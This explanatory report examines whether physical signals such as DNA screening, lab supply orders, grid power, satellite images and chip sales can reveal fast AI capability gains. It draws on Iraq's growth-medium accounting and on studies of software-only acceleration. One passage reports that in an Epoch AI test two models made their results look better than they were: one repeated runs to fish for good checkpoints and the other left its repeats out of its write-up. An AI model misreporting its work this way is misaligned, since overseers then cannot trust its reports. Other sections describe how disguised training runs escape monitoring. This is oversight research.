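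The policy replaces the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), in which the White House science office (OSTP) had also tied screening to federal research money. The main change, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* by CITI Program, which trains research staff, is that suppliers will no longer mostly vouch for themselves. NIST will verify the screeners, and the health department will publish a list of qualifying suppliers. The purchasing deadlines had not arrived when CITI Program published its summary on 30 November. The health department's older guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, only recommends that suppliers check customers and keep records.

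Some companies are asking for a stricter rule that they would have to follow. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in June calling for a legal duty to screen. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. Both chambers of Congress have bipartisan bills on screening, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants lawmakers to combine them into one law that covers every supplier.

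The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesisers, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. In April, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still described the act as a proposal. In the proposal's text, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission calls existing national rules on screening "divergent or absent".

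A separate directive on genetically modified microbes accompanies the Biotech Act, which makes news about the Act easy to misread. ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* and Save Our Seeds' *GM microbes* (2026) report that ministers and then, in November, the European Parliament adopted positions on the directive. Negotiations are due to begin on 7 December. Neither decision brought the screening duties into force.

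The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* sets out recommended practice. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were planning regulation. One option was to amend existing laws to require suppliers to verify that their customers were legitimate and to report to the authorities.

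American rules could affect foreign suppliers before other governments act. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that these suppliers may adopt the rules to keep access to the American market. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, sets a goal in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that by 2030 more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesisers will screen both orders and customers. It also wants public disclosures to stay vague enough that nobody can tell which supplier might accept a dangerous order. That is sensible, but it limits what independent researchers can learn from public data.

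### Why safe orders reveal so little

Governments and suppliers screen purchases of chemicals and biological materials to find dangerous items and suspicious buyers. This screening doesn't measure how quickly research is moving or determine whether a person or an AI system designed it.

A university laboratory that hands the design of its experiments to an AI system can keep its supplier accounts and go on buying the same chemicals. Its orders will pass every check, as they should, because nothing about them is dangerous. GPT-5's experiment at Ginkgo was similar. An outside company supplied DNA for a harmless fluorescent protein, and a customer check would have shown that Ginkgo was a well-known biotechnology company.

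A separate US policy covers the research itself. It holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk work, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Their reports could reveal dangerous projects that use only ordinary supplies. But harmless research wouldn't need to be reported as high-risk just because it sped up.

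An overseer could instead try to track the ordinary supplies that automated laboratories use most, such as plastic plates, salts and enzymes. A rise in orders might mean that research had accelerated, but it might also mean that the laboratory had a new product or a new customer, or was building up a stockpile. The basic sum in material accounting deals with the stockpile:

amount used = opening stock + purchases − closing stock

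If a laboratory starts the month with 500 plates, buys 2,000 and ends with 1,500, it has used 1,000. If it used 1,000 the month before as well, its research has not grown, even if its purchases have doubled. But to work this out, the overseer needs the laboratory's stock levels, which suppliers don't have.

Even accurate consumption figures don't show why consumption changed. A cloud laboratory could double its consumption because it signed one large client whose scientists design all their experiments themselves. To rule that out, the overseer would need the laboratory's customer and experiment records, and the experiment records would make the consumption figures much less necessary.

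### The growth medium in Iraq

Material accounting works better when the overseer has a specific claim to test. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission to inspect Iraq and verify that it had done so. Until mid-1995, Iraq claimed that its biological work had been a small defensive research programme with ten staff.

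The inspectors compared that account with Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow microbes. Hospitals use small amounts of it to diagnose infections, and Iraq said that was why it had bought the medium. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) from April gave these totals:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Imports by one state agency in 1988 | Nearly 39 tonnes |
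| Declared use by all hospitals | Less than 0.2 tonnes a year |
| Found in storage | About 22 tonnes |
| Unaccounted for | About 17 tonnes |

At the declared rate of use, the 1988 imports would have lasted Iraq's hospitals about 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four to five years, and the hospitals would have used no more than one tonne in that time.

Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake. The inspectors then found evidence of further purchases in 1989 and 1990. They also learned that the health ministry had kept buying its usual small quantities separately. It once bought a few kilograms of two kinds of medium just months after the state agency had imported more than two tonnes of the same kinds.

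Iraq said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to hospitals, where rioters destroyed the supplies and the paperwork after the war. By this account, none had gone to hospitals in areas without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq also had not sent replacements to the hospitals that lost their supplies, although it still had tonnes in storage. It produced supporting documents, which it later admitted it had "recreated".

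Besides the medium, the inspectors had questions about other purchases and about a factory at Al Hakam. The factory was supposedly built to make animal feed, but it had costly safety features that such a plant wouldn't need. FAS records that a review in autumn 1994, which included an attempt to account for the medium and equipment Iraq had acquired, strengthened suspicions about Al Hakam. In April 1995 the inspectors reported a high risk that Iraq had bought the unexplained materials for weapons and used some of them.

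A second *Note by the Secretary-General* from the United Nations (October 1995) describes what followed. On 1 July Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme, but denied putting any of the product into weapons. The inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had manipulated the consumption figures in a draft declaration later that month to account for the missing medium. In August General Hussein Kamel Hassan, who had overseen the weapons programmes for long periods, fled to Jordan. Within days Iraq withdrew its latest declaration and disclosed a much larger programme, including filled bombs and missile warheads.

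The accounting gap was one of several pressures that helped expose the programme. Iraq wanted the Security Council to lift economic sanctions, and it presented its July admission as a response to progress towards lifting them. The fuller disclosure came only after the defection. The gap mainly gave the inspectors a specific, documented reason to reject Iraq's earlier account while sanctions were still in place.

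The totals also came far too late to serve as an early warning. The inspectors published them about seven years after the 1988 imports and more than four years after the war ended.

### Why the method worked, and where it fell short

The inspectors had import records and could ask supplier countries for information when Iraq's account was incomplete. They had legal access to sites, documents and staff, often without notice. Iraq also had to declare what it had and how it used it, which gave them a figure to compare with the imports. If Iraq had not declared its hospital use, 39 tonnes would have looked large, but the inspectors would have had to work out themselves what counted as normal.

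This took a lot of work even in one country. By October 1995 the biological monitoring covered 79 sites, including 35 research and university sites and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. Only five of the 79 were then known to have played a significant part in the weapons programme. The monitoring team had made more than 150 inspections or visits in about six months.

The accounts still depended partly on Iraq's honesty. In a 1999 report, the United Nations acknowledged that its material balances often rested on totals that Iraq had declared and inspectors had not always verified. Iraq once said it had destroyed 89 missiles when the real number was 83, to conceal that it had been making engines itself. The figures matched until inspectors obtained better information.

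Inspectors never verified what happened to about 2,160 kilograms of Iraq's growth medium, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives. That is roughly 5% of the 42 tonnes imported before 1991, the total given in The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. American-led teams that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no biological weapons stockpiles. The small gap that remained in 2003 was not a sign of a current weapons programme, although the large gap in 1995 had pointed to a real past one.

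### What is missing for AI-driven research

Suppliers already keep invoices, and the new American policy will require certified DNA suppliers to keep screening records for at least eight years. But the records are spread across many private companies, and purchases within one country create no customs records. The authorities will receive reports of flagged orders. These reports are useful for finding dangerous work but don't show how much ordinary material a laboratory is buying.

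Overseers also lack a general right to inspect automated laboratories for signs of a fast capability gain. Export officials can ask about a controlled shipment, and funders can set conditions on their own grants. Both powers are narrower than the access the Security Council gave its inspectors in Iraq, which had just lost a war and was under sanctions.

The biggest gap is that the rules on export licences and DNA screening don't require a laboratory to declare how many experiments it expects to run, how much material they should take, or how much of the work AI will direct. An operator such as Ginkgo could compare its purchases with its own experiment records, but an outsider would have nothing to compare the purchases with.

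A declaration would be harder to use than it was in Iraq, because hospitals need similar amounts of growth medium from year to year, while a research laboratory's needs change with each project. A forecast of plate use based on the first round of GPT-5's experiment would have been more than four times what the second round used, even though nothing was wrong. The laboratory could keep updating its declaration, but the overseer would then have to explain each change.

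The size of the discrepancy also matters. Iraq's 1988 imports were almost 200 times its hospitals' declared annual use, so a rough estimate of normal use was enough. GPT-5's two published plate counts differ by only 21%, and an overseer who investigated every gap that small would spend much of the time on bookkeeping differences. But waiting for a gap as large as Iraq's could mean missing a laboratory that had doubled its pace.

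## Could AI capabilities rise fast with no new physical trace?

Overseers can detect research through images, power records, chip sales and supply orders only if it uses more physical resources, which software-only acceleration would not. The argument that such acceleration could rapidly increase capabilities without being caught by physical monitoring has three premises: better algorithms can make AI much more capable on the same hardware, AI systems can find those algorithms, and developers already have enough chips to run the research.

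### Better algorithms on the same chips

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that by 2026 better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. The other estimates they collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending partly on model size and how much of the training process they cover.

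Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, combines one of these estimates with the growth in hardware. The computing needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, and the physical computing available doubles about every seven. The two rates add up:

1 ÷ combined doubling time = 1 ÷ 7 + 1 ÷ 8

Effective computing, which is hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, therefore doubles about every 3.7 months. On these figures, better algorithms account for nearly half of the growth, and someone with a perfect count of the world's chips would miss that half.

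Some of this progress may depend on hardware. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate by extrapolation that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes bring larger gains at larger scale, so measured efficiency can rise as developers build bigger computers, even without new discoveries. If most progress is like this, halting hardware growth would slow algorithmic progress too.

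Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation. Developers knew they would soon have more chips, so they looked for algorithms that work well on more chips. They had little reason to look for algorithms that get the most out of a fixed number of chips, and such algorithms may exist.

### Can AI systems find the algorithms?

Epoch AI tested this by asking AI models to match an invention they had never seen (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The test used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method and 3,000 chip-hours each, with no internet access. Each model had to come up with a new technique, run the experiments and write up the results.

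On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar running times and excluded improvements that broke the rules. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5 reached 2%, according to the full report by Owen (2026), and Owen and Bye count its technique as a failure.

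Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. A company relying on models like these for research would need people to check everything.

Two newer models had an advantage because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without attribution. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to use SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, so carrying out the idea is hard, as well as having it.

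This was a test of one invention, and AI does better at other parts of the work. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Sol, given a fairly vague instruction, handled the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, by itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which AI systems were better than experts at predicting which research ideas would work. It also tentatively extrapolates that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that no model in that family reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

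In Epoch's test, Sol failed to invent something better than SDPO. Success would have left the same physical trace, so an overseer outside the building could not have told the two outcomes apart from that trace.

### Moving research onto chips that already exist

Suppose a developer has one data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts, with 30 going to research and 70 to serving customers. The developer moves another 30 megawatts to research, so research now gets 60. Meanwhile, its AI agents find improvements that make the software three times as efficient. Effective research computing rises sixfold:

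(60 ÷ 30) × 3 = 6

The meter still reads 100 megawatts, and the developer hasn't put up a building or bought a chip. Even the customers might not notice, because if the new software also makes serving them three times as efficient, the 40 megawatts left for them can do as much as 120 did before.

The developer in the example can move its chips to research only once, and moving all 100 megawatts would increase research computing by a factor of 3.3 at most. Any further growth would have to come from software. At a rate of threefold a year, the software improvement in the example would take a year, so the gain would be unusually fast only if AI found it much sooner. The site's power draw would also stay the same only if the chips were equally busy before the move. Putting idle chips to work would increase it.

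Developers do make changes like this. As Cunningham and colleagues note, OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it may still be small. Nobody could have learned of the change by looking at a data centre from outside.

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems can do research as well as experts, at running costs similar to today's, the chips a single leading developer already has could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Leading companies currently employ thousands.

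### Why experiments might need more chips

Millions of AI researchers would have millions of ideas to test, and testing an idea about AI usually means training a model. If these experiments need a lot of computing, the number of chips will limit progress however clever the researchers are. A fast capability gain would then need new hardware, which overseers might see arriving.

In the 100-megawatt example, suppose half of the research computing runs AI agents, half runs their experiments, and the new software makes only the agents more efficient. The amount of thinking still rises sixfold, but the number of experiments only doubles. If every idea needs its own experiment, research only doubles too.

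In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between research staff and computing, which measures how well extra thinking can replace extra computing. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the companies' mix of computing and staff changed as computing became cheaper compared with wages. If the elasticity is above one, researchers can make up for a shortage of computing by, for example, designing better experiments. If it is below one, the shortage limits overall progress, and Whitfill and Wu consider a software-only intelligence explosion implausible.

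Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same data, depending on how they counted computing. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted it in the ordinary way, but about zero when they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with a company's largest models. An elasticity of zero means that more thinking would achieve nothing without more experiments. Computing became much cheaper over the period, but models grew so fast that an experiment of nearly full size became more expensive.

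The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio could affect the elasticity estimate if the true ratio changed over the decade, but not if it stayed constant.

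Past inventions provide some evidence that small experiments are enough. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, that developers used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, which together draw about 8 kilowatts. Some improvements matter far more than others, so this half may not account for half of the progress. Barnett also found that among the inventions that used significant resources, the computing required doubled each year.

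Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They think the answer depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models, and further research might improve those predictions. Time could be another limit, since a large training run can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

Even if the bottleneck is real, overseers may get no warning. In the example, the developer doubled its experiments by moving chips from serving customers to research. It would need new hardware only after it ran out of chips to move.

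### Is the feedback strong enough?

Better algorithms get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. AI progress can speed up by itself only if each improvement helps research enough to more than offset this difficulty. Economists measure the balance with *r*, the returns to research effort, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one and gradually fades if it is below one.

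Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for *r*, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high after AI had taken over all AI research, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. This calculation leaves out every other bottleneck, including computing.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, doesn't assume full automation. His model treats AI research as many different tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can help by taking over more tasks, which he calls capability, or by doing more work per chip on the tasks it already has, which he calls efficiency. Neither is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration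 therefore has two conditions:

Efficiency: λη ÷ β > 1

Capability: λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is below one if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. When AI technology improves by 1%, work per chip rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The last term, σ, is how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another.

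Tadepalli estimated capability mainly from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and took efficiency from earlier studies. The capability figure was 3.45 and the efficiency figure was 1.07, but both ranges extend well below one. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations, which varied all the inputs.

The 49% is the model's estimate of the chance that progress would eventually keep accelerating, not the chance of a sudden jump in the next few years. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so anyone who finds the bottleneck argument convincing would have reason to expect a lower figure.

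Cunningham and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion about the present. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and multiply three quantities:

returns to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

The product has to exceed one. Cunningham and colleagues put the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so each extra point on the index would have to increase research effort by more than about 15%. To estimate the actual increase, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is about 9% per point. The survey figure is probably too high, so the true increase may be even smaller. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and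 they think the effect is growing.

Their threshold is sensitive to the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If efficiency instead rose tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the current 9%. Tadepalli's model is also sensitive to this rate. Learning its true value would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning all the other inputs would resolve 24%. Developers could measure the rate from their own training records, but no one could work it out from a building or a power bill.

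A software-only gain could also surprise overseers even if it didn't sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. If two parts each use half of the computing and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total computing needed falls to 55% of what it was. Even if that part needed no computing, the total would only fall to 50%. The spurt then ends unless AI can improve the other part too. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes other limits, such as those of today's kind of neural network or of silicon chips. A developer that reached one of them might need new hardware to go further.

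### Software, chips and factories

AI could also speed up its own progress by improving hardware. It might design better chips for existing factories to make, or help build more factories. Both routes are slower and leave more for outsiders to see.

| What AI improves | What outsiders could see | How soon it could help AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Possibly nothing new | Almost immediately |
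| Chip design | Orders and deliveries of new chips, perhaps to the same buildings | After the chips have been made and installed |
| Chip production | New factories, manufacturing equipment and power supplies | Usually after years of construction |

Some of the methods overseers use could fail to detect gains from better chip design. At recent rates of improvement, a developer that replaces three-year-old chips with new ones gets about four times the computing from the same power. The building's roof and electricity use would look much the same, but sales and shipping records would show the new chips. Building more chip factories would be the hardest change to miss, because so few companies can make leading chips.

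Software feedback can still lead to physical traces later. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that infrastructure can limit which software gains a developer can deploy. A company might develop and test a powerful model on its existing chips but need many more to offer it to millions of people. Better models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues say is already happening at individual companies. In both cases, the construction would come after the gain in capability, too late to serve as a warning.

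### DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step, in January 2025. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) uses R1 to argue that chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress. The model cost much less to develop than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure, which DeepSeek credited partly to better algorithms. Its release shocked financial markets, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

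The physical record would have been little help. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which it trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to the V3 technical report. At about one kilowatt each, those chips would draw around 2 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellite searches have worked. DeepSeek had more chips than that, but a complete count would not have revealed how well its algorithms worked. DeepSeek did give some warning by publishing the V3 report in December 2024, about four weeks before it released R1.

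R1 is good evidence that algorithms can produce a surprise on modest hardware, but people did the research, so it isn't evidence that AI can find those algorithms. R1 also mostly caught up with existing American models, so the surprise was more about who could build such a model and how cheaply than about a jump in what AI could do.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI began solving famous mathematical problems faster than ever before. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes one of the largest results, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems.

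A visible build-up of hardware came first. The estimated computing capacity of OpenAI's Abilene site quadrupled between September 2025 and May 2026. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. It calls GPT-6 Astra the first Stargate model, after OpenAI's data centre programme, but the nickname doesn't establish which buildings OpenAI used to train the model. Still, someone watching Abilene could reasonably have expected OpenAI to produce a much stronger model in 2026.

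They could not have predicted a wave of proofs from it. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the rate at which these problems were solved rose to at least sixteen times the old record. Ability may have risen much more smoothly than the number of solved problems. If many famous problems are about equally hard, a model that slightly exceeds the level they require can suddenly solve many of them.

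Mathematics is also where a narrow gain should appear early. Cunningham and colleagues expected acceleration to come first in tasks with easily checked answers, such as long-standing mathematical puzzles. Results on tests such as FrontierMath were a more specific warning than anything at a building site, but outsiders could see them only after a developer released the model or published its scores.

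### The search by 950 agents

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted for editing genes. This was a small job for the company, which had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform in August. If each of the 950 agents had kept a whole H100 busy, which is an assumption, they would have used about 20 megawatt-hours and drawn about 1 megawatt, or 1% of the power at a 100-megawatt site.

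No known physical record pointed to the search in advance. The agents searched existing databases, so they didn't need to order DNA or chemicals. But the search may only show what an existing model can do when a company runs many copies of it at once, rather than a rise in capability.

Claude's share of the discovery is also in dispute. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do. Finding out will probably take laboratory experiments, which will need supplies.

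## How reliable are the signals, singly and together?

How often a signal misses a real facility or flags an ordinary one depends heavily on the facility's size.

### Finding facilities of different sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten analysed how much harder a computing facility becomes to find as it shrinks, focusing on its cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Cooling visible from outside | Detection if nobody hides it |
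|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | Tall cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container | No distinctive outward sign |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small looks odd, because in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The air-conditioning units that would cool 100 chips are on 43% of American commercial buildings, so they would not look unusual.

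Some large sites might also be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than the first building at Abilene holds, but they can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that these boundaries are uncertain. The 10,000 figure rests only on Clymer's open-source test, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites with unpublished methods. The upper range is a judgement because there is little research on concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider only what is technically possible, and legal or commercial obstacles might stop an overseer sooner.

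### Small sites in electricity records

Parshall (2026) argues in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that a government monitoring its own grid may be able to find much smaller sites. Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. Parshall finds fewer candidates than Koopmanschap and Barten, who expected a 100-kilowatt load to go unnoticed among millions of mid-sized customers. Only about 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, and very few of the larger ones draw steady power day and night.

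In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged 50 kilowatts or more, six typically had a monthly load factor above 90%. If the same share held nationally, about 3,700 buildings would look suspicious. The estimate from a model of the national building stock is only seven or eight. The first figure comes from a convenience sample and the model may smooth out unusual buildings, so the true number is uncertain by a factor of several hundred. But even 3,700 buildings would be few enough to inspect.

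Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that some 4,000 sites were using 20–40 kilowatts each at the peak. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power flowing into parts of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This comparison detects only unmetered power, so it would miss an AI developer that pays its bills. The utility would have to recognise the developer's flat load instead.

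It couldn't do that if the chips were hidden inside a much larger customer's load. Parshall's answer is to inspect possible hosts at random. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site, inspectors need roughly this many visits:

3 × possible hosts ÷ hidden sites

Catching a training run of 10²⁶ calculations spread over about 130 small sites, among 235,000 possible hosts, would take about 5,400 inspections, or 2,700 a year for two years. If the sites could also be hidden in much larger hosts, it would take about 6,700 a year. For comparison, the American workplace-safety regulator does about 30,000 inspections a year. A run a tenth of the size would have fewer hidden sites to find, so catching it would take roughly 24,000 to 40,000 inspections a year.

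These numbers hold only if inspectors recognise every hidden site they visit, the grid data are trustworthy and the chips use grid power. A foreign overseer could not rely on any of these conditions. Parshall's analysis also covers only whether undeclared chips exist, so it leaves out research at declared data centres.

### Why most alarms are false

A test can be accurate and still mostly raise false alarms. Suppose an overseer has a list of 10,000 candidate sites, five of which are hidden AI facilities, and a test that catches 90% of the real facilities and wrongly flags 2% of the ordinary sites. The 90% is a realistic goal, since *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency has a target of about 90% for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material.

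Real facilities flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

Ordinary sites flagged: 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200

The test flags about 204 sites, and only four or five of them are real. Ordinary sites so outnumber real ones that about 98% of the alarms are false, even though the test wrongly flags only 2% of ordinary sites. Even a better test, one that wrongly flagged only six sites in 796, as in Parshall's sample, would raise about 75 false alarms.

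If the overseer then applies a second test to the flagged sites, with the same error rates and with errors independent of the first test's, it keeps about four of the real facilities and about four of the 200 ordinary sites. That leaves a list of about eight sites, half of them real facilities, which is short enough to investigate properly.

The second test also rules out some real facilities. Each has an 81% chance of passing both tests, so the overseer will miss about one of the five on average. An overseer more worried about missed cases could instead investigate every site that either test flags. That would catch 99% of the real facilities, but the list would grow to about 400 sites.

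### Signals that fail together

Two signals are often wrong about the same sites. Suppose 50 of the 200 ordinary sites that the first test flagged are bitcoin mines, and the second test flags all of those too. The second test can still have an overall false-alarm rate of 2%, but both tests flag about 52 ordinary sites instead of four. Only one in 14 of the sites flagged by both tests is a true positive.

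Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent signals, because a facility that looks like a normal building may still use an unusual amount of power. That is a good reason to use both to look for hidden facilities. But both can wrongly flag the same site, because a bitcoin mine that uses a lot of power will probably have a lot of cooling equipment as well. Chip sales records would be a more useful second test here, because bitcoin miners generally use specialised machines that can't train AI models.

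Repeating the same measurement can also add less than expected. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Up to 13% of runs escaped detection for a whole day, at a stricter false-alarm rate. Hardly any would have escaped if each of the day's 288 recordings had given an independent chance of detection. One likely reason is that runs that are hard to recognise in one recording tend to be hard to recognise in the next.

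The table compares the main signals. Each lead time ends when a facility could start the research, because none of these signals can be timed against a capability gain.

| Signal | Question it helps answer | Who holds the data | Lead time | Commonest innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Does a facility exist? | Satellite companies; some images are free | Almost 16 months at Abilene; much less for a converted building | An ordinary data centre or warehouse |
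| Building and air permits | Does it exist? | Local and national authorities | Eight months for Abilene's power plant | A speculative project that nobody will build |
| Utility records | Does it exist, and how busy is it? | The utility | Requests for power come early; meter readings give none | A factory, a bitcoin mine or an ordinary data centre |
| Fast power meters and chip sensors | What is it doing? | An overseer with access to the site | None | Permitted training, or other work with a similar rhythm |
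| Chip sales and ownership | How much capacity exists? | Chip designers, server makers and buyers | Weeks or months | More customers to serve |
| Customs and payment records | Where did the chips go? | Customs agencies and banks | Weeks or months if someone checks promptly | Goods in transit, or buying before a rule changes |
| Memory and packaging demand | How fast is the industry growing? | Component makers; prices are partly public | Months | Growth at other companies, or a factory problem |
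| Cloud laboratory records | What is it doing? | The laboratory's operator | None, but the records grow as the work goes on | A new client or project |
| Laboratory supply orders | Is a laboratory active? | Suppliers | Short, since orders come shortly before experiments | Stockpiling or a new product |
| Export licences and DNA screening | Is someone buying dangerous items? | Licensing authorities and suppliers | Short, but before the item arrives | Legitimate medical or defensive research |

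The signals that appear months ahead show a facility's capacity, while signals of what it is doing mostly appear after the work has begun. No combination of them measures how fast capability is rising. A company that is winning customers will clear land, apply for permits, buy chips and use more power, so an overseer might see several signals with one innocent cause. If acceleration comes from software alone, all the signals that depend on new hardware will miss it together.

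### What mistakes would cost

If inspectors visited all 204 flagged sites in the invented example, they would waste time on the false alarms and annoy about 200 building owners. The same error rates would be far more dangerous if a government planned to attack the sites.

The reliability of these signals is a central issue in the debate about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published the proposal in early 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They are mainly concerned with superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at almost everything. They expect a state that sees a rival nearing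 superintelligence to respond with anything from a cyberattack to a missile strike. If every state knows this, none should try to build it alone. But the threat only works if each state can tell what the others are doing.

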